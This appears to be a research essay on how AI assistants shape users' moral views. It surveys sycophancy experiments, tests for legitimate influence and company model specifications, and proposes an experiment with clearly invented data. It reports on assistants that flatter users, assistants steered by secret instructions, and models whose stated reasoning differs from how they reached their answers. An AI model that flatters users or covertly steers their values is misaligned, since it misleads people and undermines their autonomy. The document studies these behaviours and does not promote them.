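Neither a warmer tone nor the label significantly changed these judgments. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

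These results compare people's views after they talked with one of two assistants, so they show directly that a person's conclusion can depend on which assistant she talks to. But they don't show that agreement hardened anyone's view. The other assistant disapproved of what participants had done, and its criticism might have softened some people's views while affirmation left the others' unchanged. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

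*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, had also led the study with the critical replies. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict after one sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective. This suggests that the critical replies account for much of the large gaps in the earlier experiments.

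Studies of political opinions are also mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, released by Steve Rathje and colleagues in September 2025, reports experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused most of the change, whereas praise and validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

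Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of a smaller GPT model. The versions ranged from one told to be objective to one told to agree regardless of the facts. They did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinion, although the objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to reduce people's confidence. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

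### How a starting point can survive

Together, these findings suggest a feedback loop. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes one in which a user offers a hunch, the AI system affirms it, the user grows more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the system affirms that too. A moral conversation could go the same way. The nurse says she probably needn't give her money away, the assistant supplies reasons that support her, and she states her view more firmly in her next message, which prompts more support.

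A loop like this could keep people's starting points from losing their influence. Suppose two people start at 70 and 30, and each moves halfway towards 100 on hearing a case for giving and halfway towards 0 on hearing a case against. If each case is equally likely, the average gap between them halves with every argument. Now suppose the assistant matches each person's leaning, so that someone at 70 hears the case for giving 70 per cent of the time. She then has a 70 per cent chance of rising to 85 and a 30 per cent chance of falling to 35, which averages out at exactly 70. By the same calculation, the person at 30 stays at 30 on average, so the average gap remains 40 points however long they talk. In the long run, about 70 per cent of people who start at 70 end up near 100, and the rest end up near 0.

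If the assistant always took the user's side, the gap would grow. After two arguments, these two people would be at 92.5 and 7.5. Both might feel, correctly, that they had considered a lot of new material.

Even a perfectly rational user can be misled if she doesn't realise that the assistant has selected the evidence to suit her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user trying to discover a hidden rule. She treats the assistant's examples as a fair sample, but the assistant has chosen them to fit her guess. She might think the rule allows only rising even numbers when it allows any rising numbers. If the assistant keeps offering series such as 2, 4, 6 and 8, 10, 12, she will grow more confident and never see an example that would correct her. Under Bayes' rule, her conclusion depends on which examples she sees, not on their order. When 105 people tried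 a task of this kind with an ordinary GPT model, their average confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect.

There is good evidence for parts of the loop. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the GPT model with no special instructions agreed with a user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 54.8 per cent for the objective version. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

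It is much less clear whether the loop builds up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal problems. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Certainty also did not grow over the three weeks, which counts against the idea that agreement makes people steadily more certain of what they already think. However, participants could discuss a different problem each time, and the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. The loop should be strongest when people return to the same question with an assistant that has a record of which side they took.

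The study did find signs that sycophancy might weaken one possible interruption to the loop, which is advice from friends and family, who are more likely than the assistant to tell users that they are wrong. By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral assistant, although they spent no less time with other people.

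### Adapting to values without flattering

An assistant can adapt its advice to the user without being sycophantic. Someone who asks what she ought to do usually wants an answer that takes account of her circumstances and what she cares about. If the nurse has heavy debts, or has promised to support her parents, a good adviser will say something different to her than to a single surgeon. On the view that a person's idealised values determine what is good for her, advice that ignored her values would fail to answer her question.

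*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people defend ChatGPT's validation by citing the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who thought therapy depends on "unconditional positive regard" for the client. Others complained that praise for every position had made the feedback meaningless. Rogers' idea supports accepting the person, but an assistant can accept a user and still tell them that their argument is weak.

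Whether an assistant is adapting to a user or being sycophantic depends on which part of her message changes the advice. Her values, circumstances and reasons are premises that can justify different advice, but an assistant that starts from her opening opinion and looks for reasons to support it is working backwards from a conclusion. A test could keep everything the nurse says about her life and values the same and change only whether she adds "I think I should give" or "I think I shouldn't". If the advice changes to match that sentence, the assistant is probably being sycophantic. Tennant and colleagues ran essentially this test. When the user is in conflict with someone else, a further check is whether the advice considers that person's interests, which matter however sincerely the user discounts them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies were significantly less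 likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The line is not perfectly sharp, because an opinion can reveal something about the values behind it. If the nurse says she thinks she shouldn't give, she may be showing how much her children's security matters to her, and a thoughtful friend might lean slightly her way. Some of the average shift of 2 to 6.5 per cent could therefore be reasonable. But an assistant that infers her values from her opinion is only guessing. She may have been repeating what a colleague said that morning, and the assistant could find out by asking why she thinks so.

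## What would make an assistant's influence legitimate

Influence on someone's values is legitimate if she has no reasonable complaint about how it changed her mind. This is separate from whether people converge. An assistant could produce perfect convergence by talking everyone into the same view, while a scrupulously fair one might leave people further apart than they were before. The table gives an example of each combination of legitimacy and convergence. In every case, the nurse initially leans towards giving a tenth of her income and her brother leans against it.

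| | They end up agreeing | They end up disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate influence | The brother thinks charities waste most of their money. The assistant shows him sound evidence that one of them does not, and he decides to give. | The assistant puts the best case for each side to both of them. She decides to give, and he decides to save for his children. |
| Illegitimate influence | The assistant has secret instructions to promote giving and leaves out every argument against it. Both decide to give. | The assistant flatters them. She grows surer that she should give, and he grows surer that he shouldn't. |

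Path dependence still matters for legitimacy, because it lets whoever controls the route steer the person taking it. Suppose the order of topics moves the nurse by 25 points. If the order was random, her conclusion is somewhat arbitrary, but nobody has steered her. If a company chose the order to get her to give, she has a complaint against it.

It is harder to say in general what separates the top row from the bottom one, because all five plausible tests have counterexamples.

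### Would it have worked for any conclusion?

Joe Carlsmith's essay on idealizing subjectivism, *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a fiery orator called Bob who can convince people of anything. Crediting a discussion with Carl Shulman, Carlsmith suggests that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If Bob could just as easily have convinced the nurse of the opposite, her new view reflects who hired Bob, not the merits of the question.

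Researchers can estimate how closely an assistant resembles Bob by having it argue each side with randomly chosen people. Suppose arguing for giving raises people's scores by 30 points, and arguing against it lowers them by 10. The assistant can then move people 20 points toward either side, which is half the distance between the two changes. The case for giving has an extra advantage of 10 points, which is the average of the two changes.

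In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the same calculation for GPT-4o without safeguards gives about 13 points of persuasion for either side and an advantage of less than 1 point for one side. For the version told to use only accurate claims, it gives about 8 points of persuasion for either side and an advantage of about 3 points for the case against the theories, partly because the model sometimes switched sides. For moral questions, the advantage would show only which case people find more persuasive, and that may not be the better case.

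Carlsmith's own counterexample is that people grow attached to whichever town or family they grow up in, and few think this discredits the attachment. Someone can love her home town without believing it is better than other towns, so she can accept that she would have loved another one. But the nurse believes that the case for giving is better than the case against. If she learned that the assistant could have talked her into either, she would have reason to doubt that belief. The test therefore seems sound for influence that works by offering reasons, but not for every way of coming to care about something.

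An influence can pass the test and still be worrying. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors, and it works through its content. The book looks like brainwashing to an altruist who learns that it would convert him too, although he knows that after reading it he would say it offered a more compelling vision of life.

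### Does the person approve afterwards?

Perhaps the simplest test is to ask the person. The nurse knows her own life better than any researcher does. People often thank the friend or teacher who argued them out of something, and it would be presumptuous to tell them they were wronged.

Approval after the fact is too easy to obtain to be a good test of legitimacy. Carlsmith points out that a brainwasher who turned someone into a creature devoted to paperclips could probably make the victim regard this as "seeing the light". In a milder example, which Carlsmith also credits to Shulman, people who use a bliss-inducing machine come to see time in it as the highest good. They may have discovered something that everyone else is missing, or they may have become addicted. Their approval doesn't show which, because they would approve in either case.

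Asking people beforehand whether they want to be influenced doesn't settle whether the influence is legitimate. A man brought up to despise foreigners might be appalled to hear that a year abroad would cure him of it, and if the change required his prior approval, it would never happen. Afterwards, regret is more informative than approval, because influence tends to make people approve of it, and someone who regrets it does so despite that tendency.

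These cases suggest that it matters how a person came by her attitudes, as well as what they are now. On historical accounts of autonomy, two people may hold identical values but differ in whether those values are really their own. For example, one nurse might give a tenth of her income after years of treating poor patients, and another after an evening with a directed chatbot. A plausible requirement is that nothing bypassed a person's ability to assess the influences on her. Requiring that she chose all of them would be too strict, since nobody chooses their upbringing.

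Bypassing a person's reasoning is also a common definition of manipulation. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a paper on AI advisers, Lang (2025) describes a highly manipulative adviser as one that exploits cognitive biases, bypasses rational deliberation or plays on emotions. This definition fits hypnotic patterns of pixels well, but chatbots less well, because they mostly influence people through arguments. An assistant that tells the nurse only facts in favour of giving, all of them true and relevant, engages her reasoning but leaves out the facts against.

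Another approach defines manipulation as trying to bring someone to a conclusion whether or not the reasons support it. This definition covers the Hong Kong chatbot with its secret instructions, but not an assistant that acquired an unintended slant in training. Users of that assistant might still hear only one side and have a reasonable complaint, so the absence of manipulation is not enough to make influence legitimate.

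### Would it survive disclosure?

A good argument usually works even when people know why someone is making it, whereas many tricks depend on secrecy. Suppose the nurse learns that the assistant asked her only about strangers because its instructions were to make her more generous. If she then gives up her new view, the argument was probably not what supported it. Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which Betty feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice.

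This test can wrongly reject good influence. Betty's cause may be excellent, and she may have found better reasons for it since. The test can also wrongly approve bad influence, because the nurse might keep her view out of pride or because she has already told her family about it. Both errors would be less likely if the assistant told the person what it had left out, presented that material properly, and then asked again. The corrections at the end of Costello and colleagues' experiments followed much the same pattern.

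Disclosure also requires someone to know how the influence worked. A company can publish its instructions to a model, but it can't yet fully trace how training shaped the model's choice of questions. Asking the model is unreliable. Lang notes complaints that language models' stated reasoning can differ sharply from the process that produced their answers, although tools for inspecting that process are improving.

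### Did the person agree to it?

Consent could make an assistant's influence legitimate. A patient who starts therapy, for example, has agreed to let someone else work on her attitudes. Similarly, if the nurse asks an assistant to argue as hard as it can for giving, she has little reason to complain when it does. Consent also has the advantage that nobody else has to decide which conclusion would be good for the nurse.

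But people can consent without knowing what they are agreeing to. Carlsmith imagines someone who is perfectly happy to look at the whirling pixels that will reprogram him. Users of real assistants may not be able to get better information because, as Lang points out, it could be quite difficult to forecast how an assistant tailored to one person will behave or influence her. Consenting once at the outset is therefore weak protection. An assistant could ask for the nurse's consent again partway through, after telling her how far her answers had moved and in which direction.

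Lang also sees a limit to what consent can authorise. Someone might want a personalised adviser to override her perspective because she thinks it knows better. Lang considers this incoherent and compares it to John Stuart Mill's argument that people cannot freely sell themselves into slavery.

Legitimate influence doesn't always need consent either. A remark overheard on a bus can change someone's life without wronging her. Consent seems to matter most when it makes an otherwise unfair practice acceptable, such as presenting only one side. If the nurse asks a debating partner to argue for giving, the partner helps her by making only that case, whereas a supposedly neutral adviser who did so would be deceiving her.

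### Does the person understand her new view?

Someone who understands a view can defend it without help, notice where it stops applying, and give it up if she meets a better argument. Two signs of this understanding are being able to state the best case for the other side in terms its supporters would accept, and passing a transfer test on cases the conversation never covered. Asking her for the opposing case would often reveal that an assistant had persuaded her by leaving something out.

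However, a well-trained missionary can pass both parts by memorising every objection and its rebuttal. Many people would also fail even where nothing has gone wrong. Plenty of honest people, for example, could not give a decent argument for lying or explain what honesty requires in an unfamiliar case. A strict version of the test would rule out most of the values people hold, including those no assistant has influenced.

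It works better as a comparison. If before the conversation the nurse could name three good reasons against giving, and afterwards she can remember only one, the assistant has narrowed her view, even if it also taught her new reasons for giving. The non-directive assistant in Li and colleagues' study appears to have broadened its users' views, at least by their own estimate.

Carlsmith's egoist novel could pass all five tests. Its effect depends on its content. Its readers approve of the change, and they might well still approve after a critic explained how the book achieved it. A reader could be fully warned of the effect before starting, and former altruists should be able to state the case for altruism better than most people. If the tests are right, the novel's influence is legitimate, which an altruist may find hard to accept. But nobody is obliged to undergo an influence just because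 it is legitimate, and the altruist can decline to read the book because of what he cares about now.

### Which version of the person should an adviser serve?

The conflict between earlier and later values becomes a practical problem for any assistant that remembers its user. Lang compares generic advisers, which have a fixed outlook such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, with personalised ones, which help people live better by their own standards. Lang prefers the personalised kind, partly because people would have little reason to choose an adviser whose outlook they didn't already share. A personalised adviser would build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she would like to be, and give advice that helps her become more like that person.

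In Lang's main example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The adviser reminds her of her vegetarian ideals, and she replies that she doesn't hold them. There are three possible explanations:

- the adviser misunderstood her values from the start;
- her values have really changed;
- she still holds the ideals but disowns them because they are hard to live up to.

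Lang calls the difficulty of responding correctly when a person's values seem to change the anchoring problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" sticks to the values the person began with, which makes her endpoint depend heavily on where she started and may obstruct a real change of heart. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she now says, which makes her endpoint depend on her latest mood and may indulge a passing temptation.

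Lang's solution is co-reasoning, a continuing dialogue in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. If the user's stated values seem to have changed, the adviser asks what happened. It might ask a utilitarian who now finds the theory too demanding whether other commitments once felt that way and how this one differs. A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. The user only has to show that she really holds her new values, not that they are correct. The adviser can't forbid her anything, but it can decline to update its picture of her until the change is clearer.

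This arrangement is more attractive than flattery or a fixed creed, but it favours old values over new ones, and people who explain themselves well over people who don't. Lang accepts that a transformative experience can justify a radical change, but a woman who has just nursed her dying father may know that her priorities have changed without being able to say why.

Co-reasoning is also worst at detecting changes the adviser caused. If the adviser talked the nurse into giving on Monday, then on Tuesday she will fluently explain why her values have changed, because the adviser supplied the explanation. A change caused by her father's death would prompt more questions than one caused by the adviser.

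Lang discusses a related danger, the interference problem, in which the adviser shapes the values it is supposed to describe. If it tells the nurse that she has always wanted to be more generous, she may believe it and become more generous. Lang proposes that the adviser influence people cautiously by default, for instance by keeping to factual claims in neutral wording, and let users ask for more influence. Lang also expects many personalised advisers to be safer than one central system. That depends on how much the advisers differ, since those built on the same model could all share its slant.

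### Leaving the justification to people

A more restrictive approach is to limit what AI systems may contribute. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, as long as experiments then support it. Rivelli argues that AI may likewise suggest options and considerations, but only people may decide whether these are good reasons.

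Rivelli designed the method for public bodies, and it has four stages:

1. Researchers map the existing literature on a problem, using conventional text-analysis software, with AI only helping to interpret the results.
2. A few experts choose a guiding principle and work with a language model to draft several competing proposals, each in the form of a step-by-step procedure.
3. A separate committee debates the proposals without AI, chooses or rejects them, and records its reasons and any dissent.
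4. Officials monitor the results and revise the policy if it doesn't work as expected.

Rivelli takes most seriously the objection that people trust machines too readily, so the committee might approve whatever the model produced and pass off the model's authority as its own. Rivelli replies that the committee has to compare several proposals with different trade-offs, and that it is easier to find a flaw in an explicit procedure than in a wise-sounding recommendation. The committee also has to write a freestanding argument for its choice and can't cite the model in its defence.

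These are sensible precautions, and the last would help individuals too. But they protect how people justify their views, while much of an assistant's influence comes earlier, when it selects what to mention. People can write a sincere and independent argument from one-sided material. Mapping the literature first partly helps, because it brings in considerations the model might have left out. The nurse has no research team or second committee, but she could ask for considerations on both sides, close the conversation, write out her own argument the next day, and show it to somebody who disagrees with her.

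Rivelli's stronger claim is that nothing an AI model produces can count as a reason until a person adopts it. A language model can display an argument, Rivelli says, but only a human can assert it, because asserting it means taking responsibility for it. Rivelli offers this as a reply to the objection that a good argument is good wherever it comes from. The reply is right about accountability, since an official should not be able to defend a policy by pointing to a chatbot. It does less to protect someone reflecting on her own life, such as the nurse, who can take full responsibility for a view and still hold it only because an assistant steered her there.

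### What companies tell their assistants to do

OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, the company commits to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". It tells the models not to pursue any agenda beyond helping the user or act as enforcers of morality. If a moral question has a clear answer, they should give it plainly, without trying to persuade the user. They should not change their stance just to agree with her. OpenAI introduced the earlier February 2025 version with the aim of helping users make their own best decisions without steering them.

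The rules allow persuasion when the user asks for it, which puts the criterion of prior consent into practice. In one of the document's examples, a user says that taxes are bad and challenges the model to change their mind, and in the approved reply the model argues for taxes.

The rules on disclosure are weaker. Models must not covertly pursue goals that shape a conversation without "disclosure and consent", unless someone with the authority to do so has explicitly instructed otherwise. But the consent may come from the developer who built an app on the model rather than the person using it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. A charity could presumably build a "giving adviser" in the same way, and the nurse might take its advice as neutral. OpenAI adds that some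 forms of intentional deception break its usage policies.

OpenAI sets a stricter standard for its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment never to use hidden company instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in ChatGPT. Users can therefore turn to ChatGPT to avoid a developer's slant, but only if they suspect they need to. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 Model Spec updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on persuasion or objectivity.

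Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the models use its principles during training to criticise and revise their own answers. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says that publishing it lets people tell which behaviour is intended. This disclosure is useful, but it can't reveal a slant that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

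Companies and researchers also test whether models follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, using other language models as judges. GPT-4.1 complied with 79 per cent of OpenAI's rules on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. That model is now old. OpenAI has since released its own test suite, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), and reports broad improvement in newer models.

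Tests like these mostly judge replies to individual prompts, so they could miss an assistant that steers people by questioning only one side.

### What can be measured

Experiments can measure much of what the five tests require. Comparing assistants that argue opposite sides shows how much of their influence does not depend on what they argue. Telling a random half of users how an assistant influenced them shows how much of the effect remains once users know about it. To test a user's understanding, researchers could ask people who hold the opposing view to judge how well she states it, without telling them which assistant she had talked to.

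Consent and endorsement are easy to record but harder to interpret. To check how informed people's consent was, researchers could ask them beforehand how far they expected their values to move, then compare the predictions with the results. If people who expected to move 5 points moved 25, they had not known what they were agreeing to. It would also be worth asking people a few weeks later whether they approved of the change, mainly because their answers might reveal regret.

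An assistant that moves people by 3 points whichever side it takes is less like Bob than one that moves them by 20, but no experiment can determine how much influence is too much. Somebody also has to decide which considerations a fair assistant should mention. The nurse's assistant can't mention everything, and people who disagree about giving will disagree about what it may leave out. A panel drawn from both sides could agree on a list, which would be fairer than leaving the choice to one company, but the panel would still be making a moral judgment.

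## An experiment to measure path dependence with an AI

One proposed experiment, with about 2,600 people, could randomise the order of the considerations within a single AI conversation and measure the effects of framing, assistant and starting view at the same time. A second proposed experiment, with about 860 people, could test whether the assistant's influence is legitimate.

### The design

Participants rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that they ought to give a tenth of their income to charity. Beforehand, a panel split evenly between people who accept this duty and people who reject it agrees on eight considerations, four for and four against, and on a short text for each. One consideration might be that the money could save a stranger's life, and another that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers.

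The assistant must raise all eight, ask what the participant thinks of each, and answer questions without recommending a conclusion. Researchers independently randomise three features of the conversation:

- whether the four considerations in favour of giving come first or last;
- whether the assistant talks about money the participant gives away or money she declines to keep;
- which of two models, from different companies but with the same instructions, she talks to.

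This makes eight versions of the conversation, and every participant counts in all three comparisons. Farrar and colleagues randomised the order of two separate topics in New Haven, whereas this experiment randomises the order of directly opposing arguments within one topic. The rating question has the same wording for everyone, so any framing gap must come from the conversation.

Rahman and colleagues started every conversation with an identical message that participants could not edit, to stop the model from agreeing with an opinion in the user's first words. The same precaution would help here, but the assistant may still start to lean later in the conversation, since Tennant and colleagues found that models' own advice depends on the order of the user's points. Researchers therefore need to save every transcript, check that it covers all eight considerations, and score which way the assistant's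 replies lean.

Two other groups don't have this conversation. The reading group reads the eight texts, in either order and with either framing, and writes a reaction to each, so its members also spend time putting their thoughts into words. The questions-only group rates the charity question, chats with an AI model about cats and dogs, and rates the question again.

Everyone goes through the same four steps:

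1. They rate the charity question, mixed in with questions on other subjects.
2. They spend about 15 minutes on the activity that chance assigned to them.
3. They rate the charity question again, along with a new case, such as whether they ought to give up one weekend a month to volunteer.
4. Two weeks later, without an assistant, they rate the charity question and a second new case, such as whether they ought to leave a tenth of their estate to charity.

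Half the participants get the two new cases in the opposite order, so that a difference between the cases does not look like a change over time. The researchers should also try out the cases beforehand. Rahman and colleagues did this with their three value questionnaires, which 100 people completed in full, and found that the three matched to within half a point on a six-point scale.

### Four quantities and the noise

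Three of the quantities are differences between average final ratings:

order gap = average with the case for giving last − average with the case for giving first

framing gap = average with "gives away" − average with "declines to keep"

assistant gap = average with assistant A − average with assistant B

Random assignment makes the groups' starting views similar on average. Adjusting for each person's first rating still helps because it removes much of the variation between people. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.7, the adjusted comparison needs about half as many participants as an unadjusted one.

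The fourth quantity is the share of initial differences that survives. Among people who had the same version of the conversation, researchers fit a straight line:

final rating = constant + *b* × first rating

If *b* is 0.48, people who first gave ratings 50 points apart finish 24 points apart on average. Part of that narrowing is only regression to the mean. The questions-only group shows how much, so

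surviving share = *b* in the conversation group ÷ *b* in the questions-only group.

If *b* is 0.80 for people who only answered the questions, the surviving share is 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 60 per cent. This correction is more reliable two weeks after the conversation than straight after it, when people may simply repeat a number they remember. Researchers also can't assign starting views at random. People who begin in favour of giving may also be richer or more religious, and those differences may keep the groups' views apart.

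Moral judgments can be very noisy. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some pairs over ten sessions in two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their own usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6 to 20 per cent among 404 people, and answers were least stable on the hardest choices. So if 15 per cent of people switched sides after talking to an assistant, the assistant might have had no effect.

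On other questions there is far less noise. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied people who believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 81 out of 100. After a chat about an unrelated subject, only 1.5 per cent of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false switched to thinking it more likely false. Researchers therefore have to measure noise on the same question and over the same period as their own experiment, rather than use a figure from another study.

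### Showing that a gap is small

A study that finds no statistically significant order gap hasn't shown that the two orders lead to the same place. With 50 people in each order and ratings that have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would miss a true gap of 10 points about half the time. Treating non-significance as convergence would also reward poor research, because a team would be more likely to "find" convergence if it recruited fewer people.

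The mistake is common. Lakens (2017) reports in *Equivalence Tests* that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

In equivalence testing, researchers assume that there is a gap large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. They first decide on the smallest gap that would matter, for instance 5 points, which is 0.2 standard deviations in this example. They then run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to rule out a gap of that size or larger. If both tests succeed, they conclude that the gap is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. The interval is 90 per cent instead of the usual 95 because each one-sided test allows a 5 per cent risk of error.

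*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used such a test with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that promoted a policy. Some saw a prominent label identifying it as AI. The label changed the chatbot's effect by 0.06 points on a 100-point scale (90 per cent interval −1.97 to 2.08). The interval fell within the bounds of ±3.7 points that the researchers had set in advance, so they could conclude that the label made practically no difference.

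In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, by contrast, several changes to the chatbot made no detectable difference, but the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the chatbot's total effect. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Both kinds of test use the same formula for the number of people needed, where *d* is the gap in standard deviations:

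people per group = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *d*²

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 at the usual 5 per cent threshold, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. The formula gives 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.04, or 392 people per group. For an 80 per cent chance of showing that a true gap of zero lies within ±0.2, *z*₁ is 1.645 because the two tests are one-sided, and *z*₂ is 1.28 because the 20 per cent risk of failure is split between them. The formula then gives 2 × 2.925² ÷ 0.04, or about 428 people per group, and Lakens's more exact table gives 429.

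The second figure assumes that the true gap is exactly zero. If the gap is 0.05 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would care about, the chance of demonstrating equivalence with 429 people per group falls from 80 to about 69 per cent.

The study must also allow for dropout. In an earlier conspiracy experiment that Costello and colleagues reanalysed, about 78 per cent of participants came back after roughly 12 days. At that rate, 1,104 people (138 for each version of the conversation) would leave about 430 on each side of every comparison. The reading group needs another 1,104 people, and about 400 should be enough to estimate the noise. Asking people to return many times would be risky. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

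Dropout can also differ between groups. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1 per cent of people left during or after the conversation, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who got a single message. If people who dislike being challenged leave early, the assistant will look more persuasive than it is. The team therefore repeated its analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and the proposed experiment should do the same.

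### An invented data set

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 864 people complete the conversation and the follow-up, 108 for each version, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The table shows their average ratings straight after the conversation.

| Order and framing | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Case for giving last, "gives away" | 59 | 54 |
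| Case for giving last, "declines to keep" | 58 | 53 |
| Case for giving first, "gives away" | 49 | 48 |
| Case for giving first, "declines to keep" | 48 | 47 |

The top two rows average 56 and the bottom two 48, so the order gap is 8 points. The same method gives a framing gap of 1 point and an assistant gap of 3. Each gap compares two separate groups of 432 people and has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The next table adds the later results, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

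| Gap | Straight after | Two weeks later | New case, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 8 (5.2 to 10.8) | 2 (−0.8 to 4.8) | 1 (−1.8 to 3.8) |
| Framing | 1 (−1.8 to 3.8) | 0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | 1 (−1.8 to 3.8) |
| Assistant | 3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 6 (3.2 to 8.8) | 5 (2.2 to 7.8) |

Order clearly matters at first, since even the low end of the interval for the order gap is above 5 points. Two weeks later, the interval lies within the bounds, so the results of the two orders have converged. Order would then matter mainly to someone who acts on her conclusion the same evening. If the order gap in the reading group were 7 points, the order of the material would explain most of the effect, and talking to an AI system would have added little.

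The framing gap stays within the bounds throughout, which is positive evidence that both wordings lead to the same place.

The first result for the two assistants is inconclusive. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from −0.3 to 6.3, so the gap is not significant, but it is not equivalent to zero either. A team that stopped there and reported "no difference between assistants" would have been wrong, because the gap is 6 points two weeks later and also appears on a case that nobody had discussed. The researchers would then search the transcripts for a cause, and might find that assistant A spends twice as many words on the reasons for giving.

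The order gap is 10 points with assistant A and 6 with assistant B. The 4-point difference has a standard error of 3.4, because each gap is estimated from only half the people, so it is only weak evidence that A's users are more sensitive to order. Showing that one assistant produces more order dependence than another takes a much larger study.

Finally, suppose the surviving share was 60 per cent straight after the conversation and 80 per cent two weeks later. Two people who started 50 points apart would be 30 points apart after the conversation and 40 points apart two weeks later. Much of the convergence would have worn off, as it did after the deliberative poll in Dallas. For these two people, their starting points would matter far more than the order, the wording or the assistant.

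### Four tests of legitimacy

In the second experiment, researchers randomise whether the assistant argues for or against giving, whether its arguments are strong or weak, and whether participants read its instructions afterwards. Each of the eight combinations has 108 people, so every comparison again has 432 on each side.

The first test measures the assistant's pull, which is half the difference between the two groups' average changes. A pull well above 5 points would count against the assistant.

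The comparison should also include assistants that take no side. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports spoken conversations with AI models about whether feminism has gone far enough. Models told to argue for a side moved people towards it, but the non-directive version also moved people towards "not far enough". If a supposedly neutral assistant's users ended up close to the people who had heard only the case for giving, while those who read the balanced texts ended up in the middle, that would be evidence against the assistant's neutrality.

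A large pull isn't damning on its own. Someone who hears four good reasons for giving and none against it probably should move. The second test therefore measures whether the quality of the reasons makes a difference:

quality gap = movement towards the assistant's side with strong arguments − movement with weak ones

The weak versions match the strong ones in length and tone, but rely on anecdotes, popularity or irrelevant facts. The worst result for an assistant would be a large shift with weak arguments and a quality gap within ±5 points, because people would then be responding to something other than its reasons.

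*Just the Facts* comes close to this test on factual questions. The ordinary chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 10.9 points, while one told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8 points. The second chatbot used more stories and appeals to empathy. About two thirds of the effect therefore seems to have come from evidence and reasoning.

Fact-checkers and the panel, rather than the participants, should judge beforehand which arguments are strong. When Costello and colleagues had a model without safeguards argue for conspiracy theories, about a quarter of its checkable claims were plainly false. People still rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, higher than the 3.8 they gave to the arguments against the theories. On a value question, though, the ratings from the fact-checkers and the panel would also be partly moral judgments.

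For the third test, everyone rates the question after the conversation. A random half then reads the instructions given to the assistant and the considerations it left out, while the rest read an unrelated page of the same length. Everyone then rates the question again.

disclosure effect = movement back after reading the instructions − movement back after reading the unrelated page

If disclosure reverses most of the original shift, that counts against the assistant. Reading the instructions and reading the missing considerations might have different effects, so a larger study should test them separately.

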